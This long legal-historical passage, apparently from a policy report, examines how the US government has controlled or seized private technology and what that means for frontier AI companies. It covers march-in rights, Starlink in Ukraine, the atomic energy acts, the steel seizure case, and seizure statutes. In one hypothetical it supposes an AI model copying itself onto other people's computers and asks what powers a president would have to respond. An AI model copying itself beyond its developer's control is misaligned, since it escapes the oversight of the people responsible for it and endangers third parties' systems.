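The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal research money, while the government keeps a free licence for its own use. The funding agency also has "march-in rights", which let it require the owner to license the invention to someone else. It can use these rights if, for example, the owner is not bringing the invention into practical use or a health or safety need is going unmet. GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026) found that no agency had ever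 exercised them.

Two recent efforts could change that. Draft guidance from December 2023 would let agencies consider whether a product costs too much, which matters mainly for medicines. According to Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the government had still not finalised the guidance by March 2026, and its agencies disagreed about it. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard University by letter that his department was starting the process of licensing Harvard's patents to others. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* reports that he also planned to take title to inventions that Harvard had not disclosed on time. According to Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, the department accused Harvard of failing to favour American industry and to put inventions to practical use. The threat had not yet produced a compulsory licence when GAO published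 its finding six months after the letter. March-in rights are less of a threat to frontier AI companies than to Harvard, because they cover only inventions that came from federally funded work.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The government's rights to information help it much less when a company runs the equipment itself and sells access to it. SpaceX, for example, runs Starlink, a satellite network that provides internet access. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery since Russia invaded in February 2022. Section 1498 would let a contractor build satellites with SpaceX's patented inventions, but the Pentagon would then have to wait for someone to launch several thousand of them.

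In September 2022 Ukraine asked for Starlink support in a surprise attack on Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The NZ Herald reported that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused because he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. He had no military contract at the time, and Dennis (2023) noted that the US government was not yet funding Starlink's operations in Ukraine. Musk therefore had no obligation to the Pentagon to agree.

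Reuters later reported that Musk had also cut off service to troops who were already using it. According to Semafor's summary of the report, *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025), he ordered the cut during a Ukrainian advance that same month, surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav, near Kherson. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* adds that Ukraine later recaptured the town. Reuters' account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and in March 2024 Musk had denied doing anything of the kind, saying "We would never do such a thing" (Ukrainska Pravda, *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022*, 2025).

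American officials worried that a supplier could do the same to their own forces. GovExec's *Pentagon Looking to Make Sure SpaceX Doesn’t Abandon Them in War* (2024) describes how the Pentagon began considering a kind of contract from the 1950s in early 2023, after SpaceX announced new limits on Ukraine's use of Starlink. Under the 1950s contracts, airlines promise to provide aircraft in an emergency and get government business in peacetime. The Space Force has since set up a similar reserve for commercial satellite services.

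That September, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall asked whether contracts should say explicitly that what the military buys may be used in war, according to PBS's *Elon Musk’s refusal to provide Starlink support for Ukraine attack in Crimea*. He told reporters he expected any company with a Pentagon contract to honour it. SpaceNews reported that the military's own Starlink purchases had caused no problems. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate, senators asked the Pentagon whether its contracts prevented a provider from interrupting service on its own initiative.

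The biggest change was that the Pentagon became a direct customer. It began paying for Starlink in Ukraine, and under a 2023 agreement it buys Starshield, a military version whose terminals can use both the ordinary satellites and a more secure set. These contracts gave the Pentagon rights that Ukraine had lacked in 2022, but little power over the price.

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, using attack drones guided by Starlink. The next day Musk wrote that using commercial Starlink terminals on weapons broke the terms of service, and that SpaceX shut down such use when it found it. Jeans (2026), in *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, reported that SpaceX executives then told the Pentagon it was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000. Pentagon officials objected that the higher price was a monthly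 fee meant for aircraft, while the drones used the connection for minutes or hours. The Pentagon paid anyway, which nearly doubled the cost of a $30,000 drone. Musk called the report false and a Pentagon spokesman called it wrong, but neither explained what was wrong with it. The Pentagon said it was looking for other suppliers. Jeans found that no other company had a comparable network, and that SpaceX got only about a fifth of its revenue from the US government.

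The new contracts did not change what Ukraine could do with Starlink either. In the summer of 2026, Musk still restricted its use inside Russia, where President Zelenskyy wanted to use it to guide strikes. Mascaro and colleagues reported that Zelenskyy went to the Oval Office to ask Trump to help get Musk's permission, and that Trump did not commit to helping.

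## Atomic energy, 1942 to 1964

SpaceX could bargain hard with the Pentagon because it owned the satellites, but Congress kept companies from gaining that kind of leverage in atomic energy. From 1946 to 1954, no private company in the United States could own bomb material, a plant that made it in quantity, or a patent on a bomb. This is the fullest American case of a technology closed to private owners. Congress later let companies own reactors and then the fuel for them, but it never reopened weapons to private ownership.

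### The companies that built the bomb

The US government paid for the plants of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and hired private companies to run them. Union Carbide operated a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. DuPont, a maker of chemicals and explosives, designed, built and ran the reactors and separation plants that produced plutonium at Hanford, Washington.

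DuPont was reluctant, according to *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI. Its engineers spent a week reviewing the science in the autumn of 1942 and estimated that regular production might begin in 1945 if everything went well, but they thought the odds were poor. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the company that the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont's president was persuaded only after a call from President Roosevelt.

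The government agreed to cover DuPont's costs and indemnify it against any losses or liabilities, and in return got all the patent rights. DuPont took a fee of one dollar because critics had called it a war profiteer after the First World War. It also insisted on complete control of the work. The government sought patent rights under other contracts too. The official history of the Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge, describes a presidential directive to control the project through patents. The District's lawyers then put a clause assigning inventions to the government into new contracts and began renegotiating the old ones.

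In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find another company to run Hanford. General Electric took over the plant in 1946, although the secretary of war had pleaded with DuPont to stay. In 1950 the government asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina. DuPont's president, Crawford Greenewalt, wanted full responsibility for them and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the project. The fee was one dollar, as it had been for Hanford. According to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, the government had paid DuPont the dollar for Hanford, a $350 million plant, only a few weeks before the company announced the second contract.

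By 1946 the government owned the plants, what they produced, and much of what its contractors had invented. Congress could therefore make atomic energy a government monopoly without taking much from anyone, and DuPont wanted to leave anyway. By contrast, private investors paid for the leading AI models, and the companies that built them plan to stay in business. Although the government owned Hanford outright, it still needed a company that could run it, and Groves called DuPont's departure "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint".

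### What Congress closed in 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it the Army's atomic property. The Act kept private owners out of the field through separate rules on plants, material, commercial use, information and patents.

The Commission became the "exclusive owner" of every plant that produced fissile material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could sustain a chain reaction. The only exception was research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could still operate the Commission's plants under contract, as DuPont had, but they had to accept frequent inspections and get permission to subcontract.

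All fissile material in the country, existing or future, became the Commission's property. Anyone who owned some when the act passed was entitled to just compensation. The Commission could let people possess the material but not own it. Private owners could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell it, and the Commission could condemn any deposit it wanted.

Commercial use required a licence. Before granting one, the Commission had to report to Congress on the likely social, political, economic and international effects and then wait 90 days. Even then, it could not license an activity that produced fissile material as a by-product, except in research or in its own plants. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium always makes some plutonium, so this rule alone prevented private companies from building most kinds of nuclear power station.

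The information rule was the most unusual. "Restricted data" covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would be safe. Such information was secret from the moment someone thought of it, whereas the secrecy orders described in "Defence contractors and the government's right to use their inventions" require an official to decide that a particular invention is dangerous. The definition made no exception for a scientist who worked alone with private money. Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

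Courts have hardly tested this idea. In 1979 the government used a later version of the rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A district judge granted an injunction, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

The rules on patents depended on what an invention was for:

- An invention useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissile material could not receive a patent. Congress revoked the existing patents of this kind and promised just compensation.
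- An invention with other uses as well could have a patent, but the owner had no rights over its use in weapons, fissile material or atomic research. Congress promised compensation for any such rights that owners already held.
- If an invention was essential to civilian atomic energy and others needed it, the Commission had to declare the patent "affected with the public interest". Licensed companies could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could stop them.

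Inventors had to report any discovery in the first two groups within about 60 days, unless they had applied for a patent. To be paid, they applied to a Patent Compensation Board of at least two Commission employees. The Commission considered how useful and original the invention was, how much it had been used, and whether federal money had helped develop it. In effect, the Commission decided what an invention was worth while also being its main user, though the inventor could appeal to a court.

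### What inventors received

In 1934 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome found that neutrons slowed by passing through paraffin were much better at making other elements radioactive. The group obtained an American patent on the process in 1940. Wartime reactors also worked by slowing neutrons, so the patent looked valuable. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) follows the inventors' attempts to get paid for it.

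The inventors hoped for about $900,000, a figure they had discussed in October 1945 with Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. By June 1946 their lawyer was offering to accept $450,000. Then the new act moved the negotiations to the Commission, which did not publish its procedures for claims until June 1948. That October their business agent, G. M. Giannini, asked for $1 million plus $100,000 a year until the patent expired in 1957, or $1.9 million in total.

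Bennett Boskey, a lawyer for the Commission, replied that the process was not essential to making fissile material. He also argued that Italy's peace treaty undermined the claims of the inventors who were still Italian citizens. Fermi sat on a committee that advised the Commission, and the Justice Department agreed with Boskey that this was a conflict of interest. The inventors had trouble answering the technical argument because the evidence was secret. Boskey acknowledged that an applicant was "to a considerable extent working in the dark", while the Commission's lawyers could see everything.

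In August 1950 Giannini sued for $10 million, mainly to attract publicity and put pressure on the Commission. Less than a month later Bruno Pontecorvo, one of the inventors, fled to the Soviet Union. Giannini backed out of the suit, and the others became willing to settle for almost any amount. In the summer of 1953 they got $300,000, a third of the figure they had discussed with Bush. Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) reported that the money was for the partial revocation of the patent and for infringement by the Commission and the Manhattan District. Each inventor kept about $28,000 after tax, except Pontecorvo, whose share went into a bank account.

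Most other claimants got nothing. Turchetti found that the Board paid compensation for only one other set of patents, which covered plutonium, and that the Commission spent $700,000 in total to acquire every patent for which anyone had filed a claim. The Commission could then license the inventions to companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse. The $700,000 was a few thousandths of 1% of what the industry earned from nuclear sales abroad, whereas prewar contracts had promised inventors at least 5%.

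The $300,000 was a settlement, so it is poor evidence of what a court would have considered just compensation. It better illustrates how weak an owner's position can be when the buyer also decides the value and holds the secret records. Before the act passed, Captain Lavender, who handled patents for Bush's office, told a Senate hearing that an inventor who refused the government's offer could go to court but would have no way to get the facts needed to prove the case.

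Lavender also thought the government would be using its police power, its general authority to protect public safety, rather than eminent domain. The distinction could matter a great deal to an owner, because a government that uses its police power often owes nothing. Congress avoided the argument by writing just compensation into the act.

### Why Congress reopened the field

The patent rules had many opponents from the start. The chairman of the House Patents Committee called them "the end of the patent system", and critics in industry complained that nobody would pay for research in a field where they could own nothing. Two advisers who had helped draft the bill approved of it, writing that it had created a "socialist island" in a private economy. By 1953 the government also wanted to sell nuclear technology to other countries, and that December President Eisenhower launched "Atoms for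 Peace", a campaign to promote civilian uses.

Congress did not want the government to pay for nuclear power stations. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* barred the Commission from selling electricity commercially, except what its own research and production plants generated incidentally, and from subsidising the construction or operation of licensed plants, except under research agreements. Private companies could now own reactors under licences of up to 40 years, unless they were foreign-controlled.

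| | 1946 act | 1954 act | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors and production plants | Government only, apart from small research facilities | Private companies with a licence | Private companies with a licence |
| Fissile material | Government title | Government title, but licensed companies could hold and use it | Private title allowed, with a licence |
| Patents on producing fissile material | Barred | Allowed, but subject to compulsory licences | Allowed, but subject to compulsory licences |
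| Weapons and patents useful only in weapons | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Congress created the compulsory licences because companies that had worked for the government knew far more about reactors than anyone else, and Eisenhower warned that they could build a patent monopoly. A company could apply to use another's patent if the invention was of "primary importance" to atomic energy and to the applicant's own work, and if the owner would not license it on reasonable terms. The owner received a royalty but could not get an injunction. At first this applied only to patents filed before September 1959, but Congress later extended the date.

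Congress also kept the rule that inventions made under a Commission contract belonged to the Commission unless it gave up its claim, and the U.S. Code's *Patents and Inventions* subchapter still contains a similar rule. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, take back nuclear fuel or order a private reactor to operate. It had to pay just compensation for any damage caused by taking back fuel or operating a reactor. This power is narrower than the one over radio stations, because a president can proclaim an emergency under the Communications Act without Congress.

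Licences were not enough to bring in private money. An accident at a reactor could cause more damage than any insurer would cover or any electricity company could pay for. DuPont had solved the same problem in 1942 by making the government indemnify it. In 1957 Congress offered the whole industry something similar in the Price-Anderson Act, *Public Law 85-256*, which worked as follows:

1. The owner of a large reactor had to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, which was then about $60 million.
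2. The government would pay claims above that amount, up to another $500 million for each accident.
3. The total, about $560 million, was also the limit on what victims could recover from everyone responsible.
4. The owner of a commercial reactor paid the government $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat the reactor could produce.

A reactor rated at 500,000 kilowatts of heat would thus have paid $15,000 a year for $500 million of cover. The bill passed "with little controversy or discussion", according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. People who might be harmed bore part of the cost, since they lost the right to sue for anything above the limit. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978.

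Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years, but it still exists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors, puts the limit at more than $16 billion in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Reactor owners would now pay most of that. After an accident, every owner must contribute in instalments of up to $24.7 million a year for each reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The government still indemnifies its own nuclear contractors, and the American Nuclear Society notes that the authority for these arrangements runs until the end of 2065.

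Nuclear fuel was the last thing opened to private ownership. For ten years a company could own a reactor, but the government owned the fuel inside it. In 1954 Congress called government ownership of this material "essential to the common defense and security". In 1964 it dropped that finding and let licensed companies own fuel. It later required power companies to own their fuel, which moved the cost of holding it off the government's books. The government still ran the only plants that could enrich uranium. By then officials had found they could control the material through licences and inspections without owning it.

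### How far the comparison with AI holds

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes government checks before the largest training runs, an international inspection agency and a treaty limiting who can import advanced chips, all modelled on nuclear institutions. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, accepts the political part of the nuclear analogy and expects governments to become gatekeepers of AI, as they did with earlier technologies that affected national power. But Grogan rejects the idea that the leading AI companies have anything scarce that a government could restrict.

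Scarcity made the 1946 act workable. A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, so the Commission could count its stock, lend some out and demand it back. Model weights can be copied, so a government given title to them by law would not know who else had them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The best of these models are still some months behind the leading commercial ones, although Grogan argues, wrongly, that they had caught up by early 2026. No government can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it, so a monopoly like the Commission's could cover only the newest systems.

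Governments can also copy an open model, which they could not do with plutonium. Grogan points out that a government with its own copy can use the model without depending on a supplier's policies or finances. It has less reason to nationalise a company if a free copy meets its needs.

Belfield identifies hardware as the scarce ingredient. Each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Governments could let a developer accumulate chips only if it accepted oversight. This would be much closer to the 1954 arrangement than to the 1946 one, because companies would own their data centres but need official permission for the chips inside, just as they once owned their reactors but needed permission for the fuel. However, the government made the reactor fuel itself, whereas private companies make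 the chips, and some of the most important of these companies are outside the United States.

The analogy also depends on whether inspectors could find a secret project. Atomic plants were hard to hide, and Belfield expects frontier AI projects to be hard to hide too. The paper estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Inspectors could check electricity use, chip sales and reports from data centres. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed or if developers could spread a training run across many sites.

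There are signs of the first. Grogan cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that matched one of OpenAI's best reasoning models at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the true cost was higher. Grogan also notes that OpenAI used less computing for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and got a better model by doing more work afterwards. These examples suggest that a rule based on the size of a training run would need frequent revision, though neither shows that someone could build a leading model in a basement. Such a rule would also do nothing about someone who ran a stolen copy.

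Atomic energy also had almost no private customers in 1946. The government was the only buyer of plutonium for bombs, and nobody's business depended on a nuclear power station. AI companies sell to the public and to businesses worldwide, so a state monopoly would take away products people already use. Those customers give a company income that the Pentagon does not control, which presumably made it easier for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

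Congress could try to close only the military side of AI, as it has done with atomic energy since 1954. This would be difficult because the military and an ordinary business can use the same AI model. A bomb and a power reactor are different machines, so the law can define one without the other.

The difference in who financed the technology would affect compensation most. The Commission could acquire the atomic patents for $700,000 partly because the government had already financed most of the field. Grogan reports that Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Microsoft about $13 billion into OpenAI. Anthropic later sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If Congress transferred such a company to the state, the government would normally owe its owners the market value of what they lost.

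Congress might try to avoid that expense by restricting future work instead of taking existing assets. The 1946 act promised compensation for existing patents and material, but offered nothing to companies that had only hoped to enter the field. A law that reserved all new frontier training to the government could let an AI company keep its current models, which might be obsolete within a year. To be compensated for its lost future business, the company would have to persuade a court that the ban was a regulatory taking.

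## The steel mills in 1952

Congress passed a law before the government closed atomic energy to private owners, but President Truman had no such law when he took over most of the country's steel mills in April 1952. He had to return them eight weeks later, when the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That case is still the main ruling on whether a president can seize a company without authorization from Congress. An AI company could use it to challenge some seizures, but not one made under the proper use of a power Congress had granted, and a few of those powers remain.

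### Wartime seizures and Montgomery Ward

Seizing factories was familiar by 1952. In his opinion in the steel case, Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had let presidents seize factories, mines, transport or communications. Congress always attached limits, such as an expiry date or a requirement that the owner had first refused a government order. Seizure could still be quick. On 13 September 1918 the War Department served a compulsory order on a metal-stamping company in Pennsylvania and took its plant the same day.

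In the Second World War, presidents often seized businesses because of labour disputes. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president take "any plant, mine, or facility" equipped to produce goods if a dispute there threatened the war effort. President Franklin Roosevelt used it against Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order company. In April 1944 the company defied an order from the War Labor Board about which union represented its Chicago workers, so Roosevelt seized its Chicago properties. When the chairman, Sewell Avery, would not leave his office, soldiers carried him out. The government returned the properties after a union election, but the company kept defying the board, and in December Roosevelt seized its properties across the country.

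It was doubtful that a shop counted as a "plant, mine, or facility" under the act. A district court ruled against the government, but an appeals court held that the act covered Montgomery Ward. The government gave the business back before the Supreme Court could decide, so the justices treated the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute.

The wartime power to seize plants ended soon after the war. In 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act, a law on labour relations, Congress considered giving presidents a permanent seizure power, but the House rejected the idea by more than three to one. Under the final act, a president who feared a national emergency could ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. After that he had to report to Congress, which could pass a special law if it wanted the plants seized.

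### Truman takes the mills

The United States had been fighting in Korea since the summer of 1950, although Congress never declared war. Military spending had risen from less than $13 billion a year to $60 billion, and nearly every weapon needed steel. The government was also controlling prices and wages to contain inflation.

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union threatened to strike when its contracts expired on 31 December. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union postponed the strike. In March 1952 the board recommended terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The companies wanted a large price increase, which Truman's officials thought would wreck price controls. The union called a new strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April.

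A few hours before that deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills. Truman could have asked for an 80-day injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act instead, but Congress had passed the act over his veto, and he blamed the companies more than the union. The workers had also stayed on the job for 99 days without a contract.

Very little changed inside the mills. Sawyer appointed each company's president as its operating manager for the United States and told them to carry on, subject to his instructions. Shareholders kept their ownership, and the companies still collected and spent money in their own names and could still pay dividends. But the government now directed the companies, and Sawyer could set wages, which the companies and the union had been fighting about. This arrangement worked only because the managers obeyed, under protest.

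Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. Twelve days later he wrote again to say that Congress could reject it. Congress neither approved nor rejected the seizure.

The companies' lawyers were at a judge's home within half an hour of Truman's broadcast announcing the seizure. The next day, another judge refused to give the mills back immediately. The case then went to Judge David Pine. A government lawyer told him that the Constitution limited the powers of Congress and the courts but not those of the president, an argument that Truman's own supporters quickly disowned. On 30 April Pine ordered the government to stop holding the mills. The union walked out within minutes, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day by 5 votes to 4.

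The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May. It let the government keep the mills until it ruled but barred any wage increase. The companies and the union were making fast progress in talks at the White House that day, but the ban removed the companies' main reason to settle.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 votes to 3 on 2 June, and he returned the mills at once. About 560,000 workers went on strike over wages. Truman asked Congress for the power to seize the mills lawfully, but Congress urged him to use the Taft-Hartley Act instead. The strike lasted 53 days and ended on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

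### Why the president lost

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two laws that allowed seizures, and Congress had refused in 1947 to allow seizures as a way of settling strikes.

The government therefore had to rely on the Constitution. It pointed to the president's position as commander in chief, but Black held that this did not let a president take over private businesses to head off a strike. He wrote that deciding whether to do so was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers", not for the military. The president's duty to carry out the laws did not justify the seizure either, because Truman was carrying out his own policy. Black had no doubt that Congress could have authorised the same seizure.

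The government also argued that the companies should wait and sue for money. The Supreme Court was not convinced, partly because the losses would be hard to measure. It also cited earlier cases suggesting that owners might be unable to recover anything from the Treasury for property an official took without authority. An owner may therefore need an injunction more when a seizure is unlawful than when it is lawful.

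Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, which the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls the "gold standard" for analysing executive power. Jackson thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate.
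2. If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president has only his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome would probably depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. If the action goes against what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had set other ways to get supplies and handle strikes, and Truman had used none of the procedures for seizing a plant. Jackson was also alarmed by the argument that sending troops to Korea had given Truman extra power at home, because it would let a president enlarge his own authority by starting a war.

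The other opinions make the ruling narrower than it first appears. Black and Justice William Douglas came close to ruling out any seizure of a business without a statute. But Justice Tom Clark, who had been Truman's attorney general, thought a president had extensive power in a grave emergency if Congress had not prescribed a procedure. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion, and Frankfurter declined to decide whether a president could lawfully make a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Clark and the three dissenters, four of the nine justices, believed that a president could sometimes seize private property without a statute.

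In his dissent, Chief Justice Fred Vinson stressed uncontradicted evidence, including a sworn statement from the defense secretary that 84% of the output of certain alloy steels was going into military products. Congress had ordered both the military build-up and the price controls, and a strike or a big price increase would have ruined one or the other. In Vinson's view, Truman had only kept both programmes going until Congress could act. Vinson also listed earlier seizures, including Abraham Lincoln's of railway and telegraph lines and Roosevelt's of a California aircraft plant in June 1941. Jackson had defended the aircraft plant seizure as Roosevelt's attorney general.

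Jackson replied that the aircraft company had binding government contracts and had practically consented. Frankfurter found only three earlier seizures comparable to Truman's, and all three took place between June and December 1941, so they are weak evidence of an accepted practice. Vinson's better argument was that Truman had promised to obey Congress. But a later president might not make that promise, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto and end a seizure.

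### Three orders against an AI company

Suppose Congress passes a law letting the president, during a declared emergency, take over any data centre training a very large model, and the president uses it against a frontier AI company. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions" in its favour. The company could argue that the law didn't cover its data centre, or that no branch of the federal government had this power, but it would probably end up suing for compensation.

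Suppose a company's model is copying itself onto other people's computers, and the president sends federal engineers to run the company's servers for three days. No statute deals with this situation. Clark might well have upheld the order, and it resembles the brief seizure that Frankfurter declined to rule on. The company would reply that Congress has already passed laws on when a president may seize a plant, an argument that worked against Truman. The government could answer that those laws are about obtaining supplies, whereas this order is meant to stop an immediate danger. The outcome is hard to predict, but a judge who believed the danger was real would be reluctant to order the engineers out.

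If Congress voted down a bill allowing the seizure of AI companies and passed a licensing law instead, a president who then seized one would be doing what Congress had refused to authorise. This is very close to what happened with steel, and the company would probably get an injunction. The outcome would be less certain if the bill had died in committee, since Congress ignores most bills for reasons that have little to do with their merits. A president who seized a company under a valid law without meeting its conditions could also lose, as Truman did after bypassing the procedures available to him.

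### The seizure laws that remain

| Law | When the president may act | What the president may take | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Labor Disputes Act (1943) | A labour dispute threatens the war effort | Plants, mines and facilities | Expired in 1947 |
| Defense Production Act, Title II (1950) | National defence requires the property | Equipment, materials and, through condemnation, real property | Lapsed in 1953 |
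| Selective Service Act, section 18 (1948), now 50 U.S.C. 3816 | The owner refuses or fails to fill a compulsory defence order | Possession of the owner's plant, mine or other facility | In force |
| The steel clause of the same section | A steel producer refuses to reserve output for military orders | Possession of its plants | In force |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War or imminent war, and the owner refuses an order | Possession of plants that can make arms or military supplies | In force |

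Truman could have tried Title II of the DPA or section 18. The government told the court that Title II was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", but never explained why it had not used section 18. Clark thought the government could have used section 18 to order steel for the armed forces, have the mills ship it straight to the makers of tanks and planes, and seize any mill that failed to deliver.

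Title II of the Defense Production Act (DPA) let the government requisition materials, property and facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Congress let Title II lapse on 30 June 1953, according to Congressional Research Service (2025) testimony to a House committee, and the *Defense Production Act of 1950* chapter in the 2011 edition of the U.S. Code lists it as repealed. The DPA therefore no longer contains a general power to requisition a company's property. "The threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act" covers the powers it still has.

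Section 18 remains in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* provision. It works like this:

1. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of articles or materials that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme.
2. A government agency places an order with a company that can produce them, or whose plant it could readily convert, and tells the company that this law applies.
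3. If the order will cost more than $25 million, the president must first notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days. Breaks of more than three days do not count towards the 60.
4. The company has to put the order ahead of others and fill it on time.
5. If it refuses or fails, the president may take its plant immediately and run it to make what the government needs. The government owes the company a fair rent.

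A manager who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to three years. Congress added the waiting period in 1973, along with a rule that either house could block a large order. The Supreme Court struck down a similar veto in 1983, so the rule's validity is doubtful. If a court struck it down, it is unclear whether the court would keep the waiting period or throw out the power to place large orders.

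The section applies much more clearly to a shell factory than to an AI company. A company could argue that answering questions over a network is a service, not an "article", and that the government does not buy a publicly sold model exclusively for the armed forces. If the company rents its data centres, they may not count as its own facilities. The government could respond that a special military version of a model might qualify, and that a company "fails" if the model it delivers is not of the "kind or quality" ordered, for example because it still refuses certain tasks. In the Montgomery Ward appeal, a wartime court stretched this sort of wording a long way.

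The *Industrial mobilization* provision, 10 U.S.C. 4882, has no spending threshold or waiting period. A president can use it only when the country is at war or war is imminent, but the provision does not define either condition. The United States fought in Korea without declaring war, so a court would have to decide whether a similar conflict qualified. The president may take a plant only if its owner refuses a government order, and must pay a fair rent. An AI company could again object that it does not run a manufacturing plant.

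Neither law gives the government title to anything, and neither mentions copying information kept in a building. A company whose data centre had been seized could argue that the government may use the model there to fill its order but may not take away a copy of the weights.

### How much protection is left

Judges rarely question a president's claim that the country is in danger. In the steel case, the majority accepted that a strike would be serious but still ruled against Truman because, in Douglas's words, "the emergency did not create power". An AI company making the same argument would only have to show that no law authorised the order. It would not need to see classified evidence or prove that officials had exaggerated a threat. But if Congress had left the decision to the president's judgement, *Dakota Central*, the 1919 telephone case, suggests that a court would not ask whether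 the president had judged correctly.

The steel companies got a final ruling in 55 days, which is extremely fast for the Supreme Court, but the government held the mills throughout. A steel mill is worth about as much after two months under someone else's management as before. An AI company could suffer the worst damage on the first day, because officials could copy the weights within hours. A judge could later order them to delete every copy, but the company would have no good way to check classified computers. If jhallard is right that a seized model falls behind the best commercial ones within a quarter, a 55-day wait would also use up much of the time when the model was worth most. An AI company would therefore need a court order almost immediately, but the steel companies did not get one when they asked the morning after the seizure.

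A company that wins in court can still lose if Congress later approves the seizure. Douglas noted that Congress could do so after the president had carried it out, leaving the owner with a claim for payment. ("Government shareholdings, from AIG and Intel to proposals for AI companies" covers what the government owes for a temporary taking.) Jackson doubted that a court could protect Congress's authority if Congress did not use it, and wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

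The ruling also does not protect a company that agrees to the government's terms. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, contrasted the steel seizure with the shares the Trump administration obtained in companies such as Intel. Those companies formally agreed, though some may have done so under duress, so they are unlikely to sue. Harrell expects that a company would eventually sue if the government regularly demanded shares in return for contracts and permits. A president who wants control of an AI company has good reason to negotiate first, because a signed agreement would avoid the legal question that Truman lost on.

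## Pesticide data, AI training data and banned products

If an AI company refuses to sign an agreement, officials could, without seizing the business, demand a copy of a model, make the company publish how it trained the model, or forbid anyone to run it. American courts have made the government pay less often for publishing a secret than for taking property for its own use. They have seldom made it pay for banning a product, even when the ban left the owner with very little.

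### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company based in Missouri, invented active ingredients for pesticides. Developing one could take 14 to 22 years and typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several of those years. Before selling a pesticide in the United States, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit tests of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its tests, and it kept the results secret because rivals could have used them.

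In 1978 Congress let the EPA rely on one company's tests when judging a rival's application, and let it show most health and safety data to the public. Congress wanted to stop companies from repeating expensive research and to get new products on sale sooner. Monsanto sued, and a district court blocked these parts of the law.

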